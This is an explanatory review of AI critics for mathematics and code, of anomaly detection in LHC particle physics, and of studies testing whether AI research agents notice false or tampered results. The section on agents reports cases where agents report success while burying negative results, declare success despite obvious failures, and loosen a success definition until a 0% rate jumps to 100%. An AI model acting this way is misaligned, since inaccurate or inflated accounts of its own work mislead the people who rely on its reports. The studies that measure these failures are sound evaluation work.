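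| Where the error was | What was wrong | Familiar kind |
|---|---|---|
| Walter's 1986 proof | An operation can lead outside a family of groups | Assuming that an operation stays within a set |
| Aschbacher and Smith's lemma | Two quantities are not always equal | Claiming equality where only an inequality holds |
| Paper on Banach spaces | Some functions can increase a measure of size | Making a general claim that has a counterexample |
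| Castillo-Ramirez's 2023 paper | The proof describes some functions' kernels wrongly | Misdescribing a mathematical object |
| Zeilberger's paper | A faulty step leads to a true conclusion | Invalid inference |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | A sign is wrong | Sign error |

All six are new instances of kinds that mathematicians already knew. But some of these kinds are very broad. Almost any mathematical mistake involves an invalid inference or a claim with a counterexample, so a new kind of error could fit under these labels too. The evidence is stronger for the more specific entries, such as the sign error and Walter's assumption, because mathematics courses teach students to avoid exactly those mistakes.

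The broad labels also make the agents' success look easier than it was. Finding a new error of a familiar kind can take mathematical ability. An agent may know that an operation on members of a set can give a result outside it, but it still has to find where in 15,000 pages someone overlooked this, and which group provides the counterexample.

### Known weaknesses in new places

AI tools have also found many unrecorded errors in software, but "previously unknown" usually describes the individual bug, not the kind of bug. For example, the VulnLLM-R paper reports 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Because the model has to give a number from CWE, a standard list of weakness types, it would normally report even a new kind of weakness under an existing label.

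Spectre is a good example of a new kind of error. In January 2018 human researchers announced that many processors could leak private data through work they had done on a guess and then discarded. Programs that followed all the usual rules for safe code were still vulnerable. The existing categories didn't describe the cause well, and MITRE later added new entries to its catalogue for weaknesses of this sort. Before a model could be credited with a comparable discovery, security researchers would have to agree that no existing category described the cause. That is a much stricter test than whether anyone had reported the flaw before.

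The way people confirm vulnerabilities may also favour familiar kinds. If a program crashes while reading memory it shouldn't, anyone can rerun it and see the crash. It is harder to confirm that a program breaks a rule its designers never wrote down. Developers could dismiss a critic's report of such a flaw, and the flaw would then never appear in a list of discoveries. A list of only familiar kinds is therefore weak evidence that a model can't find others.

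### Counting what a critic missed

A list of discoveries also can't give a detection rate, because it leaves out the errors the critic missed. The AI found five errors in the papers that Castillo-Ramirez checked, which is all of them if the papers contained five but only 10% if they contained 50. For the same reason, the three withdrawals from OpenAI's 722 manuscripts don't mean that only 0.4% contain serious errors.

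Comparing two critics' findings can help estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one critic finds 20 errors in a set of papers, another finds 15, and 10 errors appear on both lists. The first critic caught 10 of the second one's 15, or two-thirds. If it caught the same share of all the errors, there are 20 ÷ (2/3) = 30 in total. Together the critics found 25 different errors, so about five remain.

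This estimate assumes that the critics' misses are independent and that all the errors are about equally hard to find. It leaves out any kind of error that neither critic can catch. If the papers also contained 30 errors of that kind, neither critic's list would change and the estimate would still be 30, but the true total would be 60 and the first critic's recall would be 33% instead of 67%.

In mathematics, formal proofs could provide a better count. Researchers could have a critic read the original articles on finite simple groups, then compare the errors it reports with those Axiom found while translating the articles. Sorting both lists by kind would show which kinds the critic missed. The count would leave out any errors that the agents repaired without reporting. The critic would also have to be trained before Axiom published its list.

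## Finding anomalies without examples of them

The critics described so far all trained on faulty work, or at least on text about it. Anomaly detection needs neither, because the program learns what normal data look like and flags anything that differs. The learner in the river-crossing puzzle did this on a small scale by rejecting every move it had not seen in a correct solution.

Particle physics is a good place to test the idea because some of its searches look for particles that nobody has described. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) collides protons 40 million times a second. Almost all the collisions produce events predicted by the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces. Physicists call these events "background" and events from anything new "signal". Vami (2026) points out in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* that nobody can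 design a separate search for every conceivable signal, so searches built around particular theories leave gaps.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each item into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the item from them. Training on normal data reduces the reconstruction error,

error = |z − D(E(z))|²,

where z is the item, E is the part that compresses and D is the part that rebuilds. The network learns the regularities of normal data, so it should rebuild normal items well and unfamiliar ones badly. The error then serves as an anomaly score.

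An autoencoder can detect an item that breaks the usual relationship between measurements but miss one with extreme values that fit it. Suppose every normal item has two measurements and the second is always twice the first, as in (3, 6). An autoencoder can store the first number and double it to recover the second. Given (3, 1), it returns (3, 6), a squared error of 25. Given (300, 600), it returns (300, 600) with no error, even if every training item was less than a hundredth of that size.

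*Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026), a review of these methods, describes a related weakness in real data, a bias towards complexity. A jet is a narrow spray of particles, and jets from top quarks have more internal structure than ordinary ones. An autoencoder trained on ordinary jets flags top-quark jets, but one trained on top-quark jets is poor at flagging ordinary jets, because simple items are easy to compress even when they are unfamiliar. By the same logic, an autoencoder trained on long, intricate proofs might not flag a wrong proof of two lines.

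### Low probability and the choice of features

Another method estimates the probability density p(z) of normal data and uses 1/p(z) as the anomaly score, so the rarest items score highest. The density can be estimated with a normalizing flow, a network that converts complicated data into a simple bell-shaped distribution, for which densities are easy to calculate.

However, the ranking depends on how people measure the data. Suppose a factory makes square tiles whose areas y, in square metres, have density e^(−y). If inspectors record the side length s instead, where y = s², the density for the same tiles becomes 2s·e^(−s²).

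| Tile | Density by area | Density by side |
|---|---|---|
| Side of 1 cm | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Side of 1.5 m | 0.11 | 0.32 |

The large tile is more unusual than the small one if we compare their areas, but less unusual if we compare their side lengths. Amram and colleagues use the same relationship to show that low density depends on how the data are measured as well as on the data themselves. They add that a suitable change of measurement can make every item equally probable, so that none is unusual.

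Leaving a feature out hides any anomaly that shows only in that feature. If the inspectors record only size, no detector can flag a cracked tile. Likewise, a detector that describes programs by the words in them may flag an odd variable name but miss a reversed comparison.

### Comparing two samples

Weak supervision avoids some of these problems by training a classifier to tell two samples apart. Nobody labels the individual items. The method requires only that one sample contain a larger share of signal than the other. If the shares are f₁ and f₂, an item's density in the first sample divided by its density in the second is

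(f₁L + 1 − f₁) / (f₂L + 1 − f₂),

where L is the item's density in pure signal divided by its density in pure background. Whenever f₁ is larger than f₂, this ratio rises with L, so a classifier that learns to separate the samples also learns to separate signal from background.

Suppose signal makes up 2% of the first sample and none of the second. The ratio is then 2.98 for an item that is 100 times as common in signal as in background, 1 for an item equally common in both, and 0.98 for an item that never occurs in signal. Measuring side instead of area would multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the ranking would stay the same.

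Physicists get their two samples from an assumption about mass. A new particle would usually produce events clustered around its own mass, so they compare events in a narrow range of masses with events on either side, and repeat this across the spectrum. The background has to be the same in both samples, because the signal is so rare that any other difference will dominate the training. The classifier also needs enough signal to learn from, because without any it learns random fluctuations.

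The method would be hard to apply to code. A classifier trained on programs from two teams, one of which ships more bugs, would probably learn the teams' habits of naming and layout rather than the bugs.

### Significance improvement

Physicists judge a detector by how much it makes a signal stand out. If a sample contains S signal events and B background events, the significance of the signal is roughly S/√B standard deviations (σ), because the background count varies randomly by about √B. By convention, a discovery requires 5σ, which background alone would reach about once in 3.5 million tries.

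A detector that keeps a share ε_S of the signal (the signal efficiency) and a share ε_B of the background (the background efficiency) multiplies the significance by

significance improvement = ε_S / √ε_B.

Suppose 2,000 signal events lie among 4 million background events, for a significance of 1σ. A detector that keeps 30% of the signal and 0.1% of the background leaves 600 signal events and 4,000 background events. This multiplies the significance by 0.3/√0.001, or about 9.5, which is enough for a discovery. If the detector kept 10% of the background instead, it would multiply the significance by 0.95, making the signal slightly harder to detect.

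Even in the successful case, only 600 of the 4,600 selected events are signal, a precision of 13%. A detector with this precision can still be excellent for physics, because physicists count events in bulk and never need to know which ones were real. But programmers reviewing code have to read every flag, and they would soon switch off a critic that was wrong 87% of the time.

### The search at CMS

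CMS is one of the LHC's large detectors. The CMS Collaboration (2024), in *Model-agnostic search for dijet resonances with anomalous jet substructure in proton-proton collisions*, reports its first machine-learning search for signals that nobody had specified. The search still assumes that a heavy particle decays into two lighter ones, each of which produces a jet with unusual internal structure. The physicists used five methods because they couldn't know which would suit an unknown signal.

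| Method | How it selects events |
|---|---|
| VAE-QR | An autoencoder flags jets that it reconstructs badly |
| CWoLa Hunting | A classifier compares a range of masses with its neighbours |
| TNT | As above, but an autoencoder first uses one jet in each event to pick likely signal for training on the other |
| CATHODE | A classifier compares real events with artificial background from a density model |
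| QUAK | Density models of simulated background and simulated signals score each event |

For each method, the team then looked for a bump in the masses of the selected events. To measure sensitivity, they added simulated signals and repeated the analysis. The baseline was a search that ignored jet structure.

The largest gain was for a particle that produces two jets with six parts each, which the best method could have discovered at a production rate 6.4 times lower than the plain search needed. For each of the four main test signals, the best method improved on the plain search by a factor of at least 2.6, but no single method was best for all of them. Traditional selections, which match a known pattern, helped with the signals they were designed for, but the two-part selection was worse than no selection at all for three-part signals, as was the three-part selection for two-part signals.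 The anomaly detectors improved on the plain search for both kinds of signal.

But the anomaly detectors didn't help everywhere. The published tables compare upper limits (the highest production rates the data would still allow) for 43 combinations of signal and mass. In 18 of them, even the best anomaly detector was expected to set a weaker limit than the plain search. Most of these signals had either only one unusual jet or structure too fine to distinguish from an ordinary jet's.

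QUAK provides something close to a held-out test. It uses simulated signals as hints about what an anomaly might look like. Removing one signal from the hints reduced sensitivity to that signal by about 30%, though examples of other signals still helped. All the methods were less sensitive than a search designed for the signal in question.

None of the methods found a significant excess in the real data. The largest was 2.9σ, from a version of CATHODE that also looked for signs of bottom quarks. At any one mass, background alone would produce an excess that large about once in 530 tries, but the team examined many masses with several methods. If this amounted to 50 independent tests, background alone would produce at least one such excess about 9% of the time.

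When a search finds nothing, the methods may have missed something or there may have been nothing to find, so physicists also test them on particles they know exist. Gambhir, Mastandrea and colleagues looked for the Upsilon, a long-known particle, in collisions where other debris almost hides it (*Isolating Unisolated Upsilons with Anomaly Detection in CMS Open Data*, 2025). CATHODE raised its significance from 1.6σ to 6.4σ without any simulated signal or background, while the best selection on a single feature reached 4.1σ. In a control sample where no such particle should appear, the same analysis gave only 1.6σ.

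This is good evidence that the method can find a real signal in real data. But the researchers knew the Upsilon's mass, and they chose the three features partly because they revealed the particle well. Some other sets of features created false peaks. Researchers looking for an unknown particle would have to choose features without knowing its mass or which features reveal it.

Vami's account of the latest results, from September 2026, still reports no new particle. It describes two anomaly detectors that now run during data-taking, when each collision must be kept or permanently discarded within a few microseconds. The detectors selected more than four billion events in 2024, and the next step is to search them.

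### Choosing a detector without knowing the signal

Every detector has settings, such as how many numbers an autoencoder may store. Developers usually tune settings on examples of what they want to find, but here they have none. Abreu de Souza, Barros and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to New Physics Phenomena in Anomaly Detection*, measured how much this matters by training four kinds of detector on simulated background and testing them on six simulated signals.

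The settings hardly affected one common measure, the chance that a random signal event scores higher than a random background event. The researchers then mixed a weak signal into the background and tested whether the mixture's scores differed from those of pure background. The strength of the evidence for a signal varied considerably with the settings, and no setting was reliably best. The choice of statistical test mattered even more. One test gave no evidence of any signal with any detector, while another, more sensitive to extreme scores, gave evidence of most of the signals.

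Abreu de Souza and colleagues report two other results that are relevant to critics. Autoencoders that reconstructed the background more accurately were no better at detecting signals, so a better model of normal data doesn't guarantee a better detector. The detectors also disagreed about which events were anomalous. The researchers suggest combining detectors with different settings, a sensible precaution when nobody can tell which one is right.

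Hein, Kasieczka and colleagues (2025), in *How to pick the best anomaly detector?*, propose a way to choose. Nobody can calculate significance improvement on real data, because that requires knowing which events are signal. Their substitute, ARGOS, uses a background template, a sample built to resemble the background alone. If a detector keeps a share ε_data of the real events and a share ε_template of the template,

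ARGOS = ε_data / √ε_template − √ε_template.

In the earlier example, the detector keeps 0.1% of the background. Out of 4,002,000 real events it should therefore keep about 4,000 if there is no signal, but it keeps 4,600. ARGOS measures this surplus relative to its expected random variation. With a perfect template it equals

f × (significance improvement − √ε_B),

where f is the share of signal in the data. Since f is the same for every detector and √ε_B is usually tiny, the detector with the highest ARGOS should have close to the highest significance improvement.

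Hein and colleagues tested this on simulated collisions by using ARGOS to choose which stages of a network's training to keep. Researchers usually choose by the classifier's average error on data kept out of training. In one of the paper's examples, this error had no visible relationship to significance improvement, because nearly all events are background and dominate the average. When they chose stages of CWoLa Hunting's training by average error, the improvement dropped below 10 with 900 signal events among a million background events. With ARGOS, it stayed above 10 until there were only about 600 signal events.

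ARGOS still depends on the template. If the template misrepresents the background, a detector can score highly by finding the discrepancy. For code or proofs, the equivalent of the template would be a large sample known to contain no faults of any kind, which nobody can supply.

### When detection is learnable

Amram and colleagues cite a proof that no statistical test can detect every possible departure from the background. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) similarly ask when a program trained only on normal data can learn to recognise individual items from classes absent from its training data.

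In their set-up, the learner receives n examples of normal data. In use, a share α of the items come from an unknown source, and the learner's risk is the average cost of its mistakes:

R = (1 − α) × R_normal + α × R_abnormal.

Detection is learnable if some algorithm's risk approaches, as the number of training examples grows, the lowest that any available rule could achieve. The same rate of improvement must hold for every pair of normal and abnormal distributions under consideration. This is a demanding requirement for a learner with no abnormal examples. Balcan and colleagues' basic guarantee, by contrast, covers only new work from the same distribution as the training sample.

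If normal and abnormal data can have any pair of distributions, detection is not learnable, because the two can overlap. Suppose a working sensor gives readings spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a broken one gives readings spread evenly from 8 to 12. A reading of 9 could come from either. It is best to flag it only if broken sensors produce more than about 29% of all readings. Readings from working sensors contain no information about how many readings come from broken ones, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

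A critic that sees a program without its task faces this kind of overlap. For example, a billing program that rounds halves to the nearest even number is right for one client and wrong for another, and the critic can't tell which client the program is for, however much correct code it has learned from.

Fang and colleagues prove that even when normal and abnormal data never overlap, a standard type of neural network can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. With finitely many inputs, the learner can accept those it has seen and reject the rest. If there were 1,000 possible inputs and 10,000 normal examples, this rule would wrongly reject at most about 4% of new normal items on average, and it would never accept an abnormal one. But there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible programs of 200 characters, so a learner could see only a tiny fraction of them.

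Detection can also be learnable if there are only finitely many possible normal distributions, provided that, for each one, a single rule comes close to the best possible performance against every abnormal distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector.

Fang and colleagues had required one rate of improvement for all cases. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relaxed this and let the learner take as many examples as it needed. They proved that detection can still be unlearnable when normal and abnormal data don't overlap, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. This is because any finite sample leaves gaps between the examples, and abnormal data can lie in any of them. If the normal readings so far are 2.1, 2.4 and 2.9, a reading of 2.5 could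 be normal or abnormal.

Detection becomes learnable again under further assumptions, such as a minimum distance between normal and abnormal data. The learner can then accept anything within that distance of a known normal example and reject everything else. It never accepts an abnormal item, and it accepts more of the normal ones as examples accumulate. Detection is also learnable if normal and abnormal data don't overlap and either distribution has a sufficiently smooth density. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data often have such properties.

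Faulty code can be almost identical to correct code as text. Changing `<` to `<=` adds one character and can make a program read past the end of an array. The two versions may differ much more when described by what they do, so the choice of features matters as much here as it did for the tiles. A large language model's internal representation of a program might separate faulty code from correct code in this way, but only for faults whose consequences it represents.

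### Unusual and wrong

An anomaly score measures how far a piece of work departs from the training data, while a critique has to state that something is wrong and why. The score is often a poor guide to whether the work contains an error.

| | Correct | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Common | A loop that stops at the last item in an array | `printf(name)` in C code from the early 1990s |
| Unusual | A valid proof by a rare method | A program that releases the same memory twice |

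An anomaly detector flags the bottom row. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 solutions are faulty, and half of the faulty ones and 90 of the sound ones look unusual. Flagging everything unusual would catch ten faults and raise 90 false alarms, for a recall of 50% and a precision of 10%. Precision would probably be lower for research papers, which are supposed to contain something new. The detector would also miss a common mistake such as `printf(name)`.

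Even in physics, where researchers hope to find anomalies, flagged events need further investigation. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) warns that a classifier can flag events because of quirks in the equipment, such as drifting calibration, so physicists have to find out what made those events unusual.

Vami describes a trial of this step on a known particle, the top quark. CMS researchers applied weak supervision to data containing top quarks, without labelling any of them, and the classifier picked out a clear top-quark signal. The researchers then shuffled one measurement at a time between events to see which measurements affected the score most. Comparing the flagged events with the rest on those measurements showed a jet with a mass of about 173 GeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass), a bottom quark and three parts, which matches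 the top quark. Physicists could easily recognise it because they already had a theory of the top quark, but they would have no such theory to compare a new particle with.

Amram and colleagues add that the data that suggested an explanation can't provide a fair test of it. If no new data will arrive, they recommend setting aside 20% to 50% of the existing data at the start for a follow-up search aimed at the suspected signal.

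Reviewers of code or proofs could divide the work in a similar way. An anomaly detector would mark odd passages, including some that resemble no known fault, and a critic would then look for a broken requirement or a counterexample. But the critic couldn't tell a new kind of error from a valid proof that uses a rare method unless it could work out what the passage ought to do.

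## Whether AI agents notice results that should not be there

Most of the critics discussed so far read finished work. Language-model agents also run experiments and interpret the results, which may themselves be wrong. A sensor may fail, a bug may scramble a column of numbers, or someone may swap two labels, and nobody tells the agent what to look for.

Suppose an agent times a program and gets zero seconds. The agent should notice that the result is odd, doubt it enough to check the timer, and withdraw any claim that depends on the result. If it fails at any step, it may report that the program is extremely fast, and the report won't show which step failed.

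Noticing an odd result requires some expectation of a normal one. Statistical anomaly detectors derive this expectation from normal data, but an agent's expectations come mostly from pretraining text, and they can either help it spot an odd result or lead it to ignore one.

### False results in a research loop

*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tested whether agents question false results in neuroscience. It turned 30 published papers into simulated research projects. The agent proposes a question and then a study, and the program gives hints until the proposals match something in the paper. The program then describes the study's result, and the agent can repeat the study, explore another question or draw a conclusion.

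The program sometimes replaced the real result with a false one that a model had written in advance. GPT-5-Pro checked that each false result contradicted the paper, was subtle enough to deceive, and couldn't support the paper's conclusion. Cui counted a false result as spotted if the agent immediately requested a repeat of the study. The models tested were o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

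Cui first showed the models the false results on their own and asked whether each was scientifically valid. Many models were right about 50% of the time, which Cui describes as close to chance. Within the research loop, the share of false results that agents spotted could be even lower. Cui attributes this to "cognitive tunneling", in which keeping track of a long project and maintaining a coherent story leave less attention for questioning the latest result.

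But agents repeated studies far more often after false results than after valid ones, which is hard to reconcile with guessing. Suppose an agent repeats the study after 30% of false results and 3% of valid ones, and a fifth of all results are false. In 100 results, it repeats the study after six of the 20 false ones and about two of the 80 valid ones, so about 71% of its repeats follow a false result. If it chose at random, only 20% would. An agent can therefore spot far fewer than half of the false results and still be much better than chance at telling them from valid ones.

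The 50% from the first test is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't measure how well the models told valid results from false ones. By Cui's description, that test used only false results, so a model that called everything invalid would have scored 100%.

Causes other than distraction may also explain the fall within the loop. Repeating a study uses up one of a limited number of turns. An agent might doubt a result but prefer to test it through a different question. Agents wrote their reasoning before each action, but Cui scored only the action, so an agent that noticed something odd and carried on counted as having missed it.

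Some of the false results may have been impossible to spot. If a real experiment found that a drug increased the activity of certain cells, a false report of a decrease might look just as reasonable to anyone who hadn't read the paper. Cui doesn't report how many of the false results neuroscientists would have caught. The agents also had some help, because the prompt after every result included a reminder that they could repeat the study if the outcome seemed unreliable. Such reminders can matter a lot, as when a list of error types helped a model find omissions.

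### Reversed and missing data

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) changed the data files themselves. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and on GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra.

One question asks which gene researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1. Zhang and Li made three altered versions of the file:

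- In the first, they shuffled the cells and genes, which leaves the answer unchanged.
- In the second, they deleted PECAM1, so the data no longer support any answer.
- In the third, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so the data point to PAX7.

They made similar versions for the other questions and used a statistic chosen in advance to check that each change had the intended effect.

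Shuffling made almost no difference. After the deletions, the Claude agents' average score fell only from 95% to 77%. In 35% of runs, they said that the data couldn't settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. On the hamstring question, Opus 5.5 noted that PECAM1 was missing from the file and chose it as "the only option left". When Zhang and Li reversed the data, the Claude agents followed the new evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

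Keeping the original answer isn't always a mistake. The hamstring question asks which marker researchers used, and changing the file doesn't change what they did. Choosing the fourth option is also sensible when the other three are clearly wrong. When Zhang and Li added an option saying the data were insufficient, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of runs with deleted evidence and never with the original data. Their score for the original answer after deletion fell to 31%. So in many of these runs the agents had noticed the missing evidence but had no good way to act on it in the original answer format.

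In another case, Zhang and Li edited the data so that RHO, a gene typical of the eye's rod cells, appeared active in its cone cells instead. Sonnet 5 found that RHO's activity averaged about 55 in cones and 0.8 in rods, wrote that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated", and answered "rods" from its knowledge of biology. Zhang and Li treat this as a failure to follow the evidence, but Sonnet was right that RHO is typical of rods and that something was wrong with the column.

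The two studies therefore reward opposite behaviour. In InquiTree, agents succeed by distrusting a false result, whereas on Zhang and Li's main measure they score by accepting reversed data. In practice, an agent should report the conflict and say which side it trusts and why, as Sonnet did. Most agents that kept the original answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict. Some may still have noticed one, because agents claimed that the data fully supported the answer in only 13% of these runs, compared with 84% of runs where they followed the reversed data.

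### Why graders rewarded the expected answer

The benchmark compares each answer with a fixed key. After a reversal, the key still contains the original answer, so an agent that follows the new data gets no credit. Zhang and Li found that, under this scoring, a run that followed the reversed data had only an 11% chance of outscoring one that didn't, with ties counted as half a win.

Language-model judges did no better, even though they could read a shortened record of each agent's analysis. A judge based on Opus 5.5 scored 12%, and one based on GPT-5.6 Sol scored 10%. The judges also had the original answer as a reference and didn't know that anyone had altered the data, which helps explain the low scores. When Zhang and Li told them that matching the reference was not enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support its answer, their scores rose to 83% and 73%.

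The problem can also arise without tampering. Zhang and Li began with 22 questions that a simple statistic should have settled, but dropped four because the original data didn't support the official answer. In one of the four, a gene the question depended on was missing from the files. An agent that relied on the data would have lost credit on these questions too. Using such scores as a training reward would presumably teach agents to trust the expected answer over their own measurements.

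### Blindness or prior knowledge

An agent might keep the original answer because it can't analyse the data, or because it already believes the answer. To find out which, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten questions with meaningless codes. The evidence stayed the same, but the agents could no longer use what they knew about each gene. The table shows the results for the Claude models.

| | Real gene names | Coded names |
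|---|---|---|
| Correct with the original data | 94% | 91% |
| Correct without any data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Score for the original answer after deletion | 79% | 52% |

The agents could evidently analyse the data, but their prior knowledge seems to have stopped them from following it. The GPT models changed in the same way. Prior knowledge may not be the whole explanation, though, because coding the names also removes other clues. When Zhang and Li compared individual runs, agents followed reversed data about as often on questions they could answer without data (62%) as on the others (57%).

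Replacing the gene names with codes also hides the anomaly. High PAX7 activity in cells that line blood vessels is suspicious, but an agent has no reason to question it when the gene appears only as a code such as G21386. So the experiment shows that agents can read the data when nothing looks wrong, but it doesn't test whether they notice a result that should not be there.

Agents did follow the data in Zhang and Li's four synthetic genetics problems. The data were artificial, so the agents had no published result to remember. In one problem, Zhang and Li swapped the sick and healthy groups, which should reverse the sign of the difference between them. Opus 5.5's estimate changed from 1.87 to −1.87, exactly as the swap required, but it scored zero both times because the true values were 2.40 and −2.40. Overall, the Claude agents' answers changed in the right way in 53% of runs, while repeated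 runs on unchanged data agreed 47% of the time. Inconsistent analysis therefore seems to have limited them more than reluctance to follow the data.

The agents were worse at noticing when a signal had disappeared. In two of the problems, Zhang and Li shuffled the genetic data or the measured traits so that they no longer matched. The Claude agents fitted their usual model and reported its estimate, never saying that the data couldn't support an answer. They had no remembered answer to defend, so this looks more like a failure to notice the problem.

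### From doubt to a changed conclusion

Even an agent that recognises a problem may not change its conclusion. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports that agents working on 100 research tasks often judged their results correctly but didn't act on that judgement. Agents left contradictory evidence unaddressed in 60.8% of the analyses, and in 78.1% they reported success while burying negative results.

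In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in tasks such as identifying the ions in a solution. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b. In 68% of the records they analysed, the agent gathered evidence and carried on without using it, and in 71% it never updated a belief. In just 26%, it revised a belief because a result had refuted it.

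These percentages don't show how often agents ignored a result that should have changed their conclusions, because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct may have nothing to revise. Some of the unused evidence may also not have mattered much, since agents ignored evidence more often in routine procedures (82% of records) than in tasks that required them to test hypotheses (60%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in the records, even though it was one of the models under test.

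In *AGON*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe failures from their own automated research system. They don't report how often each failure occurred or which model was responsible, so the cases are only illustrations. The right-hand column below gives the step that seems to have failed.

| What happened | Step |
|---|---|
| A robot's control program never touched its target in 1,280 episodes, but every episode reported normal completion | Noticing |
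| Videos showed robot grippers closing on empty air, and the agent treated them as normal evidence | Noticing |
| A search program performed badly because its reward was inverted, and the agent gave a plausible explanation without checking the reward | Doubting |
| A success rate jumped from 0 to 100% because the system had loosened its definition of success | Revising |

These are ordinary faults. An inverted reward is a sign error, which any programmer would know to check for. The agent didn't have to notice the problem by itself, because it was prompted to explain the poor performance. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, likewise report agents declaring success despite obvious failures in their four attempts to automate research. Agents can evidently miss familiar kinds of error when the only sign is an odd result.

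### A measure of surprise

Instead of relying on an agent to mention that a result is odd, researchers can measure how much the result changes its beliefs. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, built a system that does this to search datasets for surprising findings. It asks GPT-4o n times whether a hypothesis is true, runs an experiment, shows the model the result and asks another n times. If k₁ answers were "true" before the experiment and k₂ after it, the system estimates the model's belief as

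before = (1 + k₁) / (2 + n)

after = (1 + k₁ + k₂) / (2 + 2n).

The second formula includes the earlier answers, so the updated belief depends on both the result and the model's earlier belief. In the original version, a result counts as surprising if it moves the belief across 0.5.

Suppose the hypothesis is that people with higher incomes save more, and n is 30. If 24 answers are "true" before the experiment, the belief is 25/32, or 0.78. If three are "true" afterwards, the belief falls to 28/62, or 0.45, and the result counts as surprising. If nine are "true" afterwards, the belief falls only to 34/62, or 0.55, and the result doesn't count as surprising.

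People with graduate training in science or engineering agreed that 67% of the findings from this search were surprising (95% confidence interval 63% to 71%). When the search instead asked GPT-4o directly whether something was surprising, the figure was 11%. Comparing the model's answers before and after a result was therefore a much better guide to what people find surprising than asking for its opinion. But the 67% figure is comparable to precision, so it doesn't measure how many results would surprise a person but not the model.

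The original rule also works badly for firm beliefs. If all 30 answers are "true" beforehand, the belief starts at 0.97. Even if 29 of the 30 later answers are "false", it falls only to 0.52, so the result doesn't count as surprising. But results that should not be there often contradict firm beliefs. In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues changed the measure to the size of the shift, which would be a substantial 0.45 in this example, and added a setting that gives new evidence more weight.

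They also report a test in which GPT-4o gave up a firm belief too easily. It started with a belief of 0.96 that health strongly predicts lifespan. After it read 25 supporting and 25 contradictory statements, its answers implied a belief of 0.51, as if it had started with no opinion, whereas the formula would have given 0.74. The test covered only one hypothesis and an old model, but the result is the opposite of what Zhang and Li found. The form of the evidence may matter, since GPT-4o read plain statements, while Zhang and Li's agents had to find the contradiction in a data file.

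The measure works only for hypotheses that someone has thought to state. If the robotics agent had first estimated the chance that the robot would touch its target at least once in 1,280 episodes, zero contacts would have caused a very large shift. But nobody had thought to ask, because the answer seemed too obvious. A measured surprise could also be either a discovery or a bug, so someone still has to investigate it.

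### Newer models

The models in InquiTree all date from 2025, and AutoDiscovery's main experiments used the older GPT-4o. Zhang and Li tested more recent models, but neither they nor Cui tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

The research group Epoch AI has tested Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on its own everyday work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that neither model, nor any of four others, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. However, the study wasn't designed to show whether models notice odd results. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the tasks in an October version as ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

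More capable models won't necessarily be better at following unexpected evidence. In Zhang and Li's study, Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate of the three Claude models on the original data, at 87%, but followed reversed data most often, in 72% of runs. Sonnet 5 was 100% accurate on the original data and followed the reversed data in 52% of runs. Sonnet also answered more questions correctly without any data, which suggests that its stronger prior knowledge made it less responsive to the evidence. With so few models and only 18 questions, the difference could easily be due to chance.
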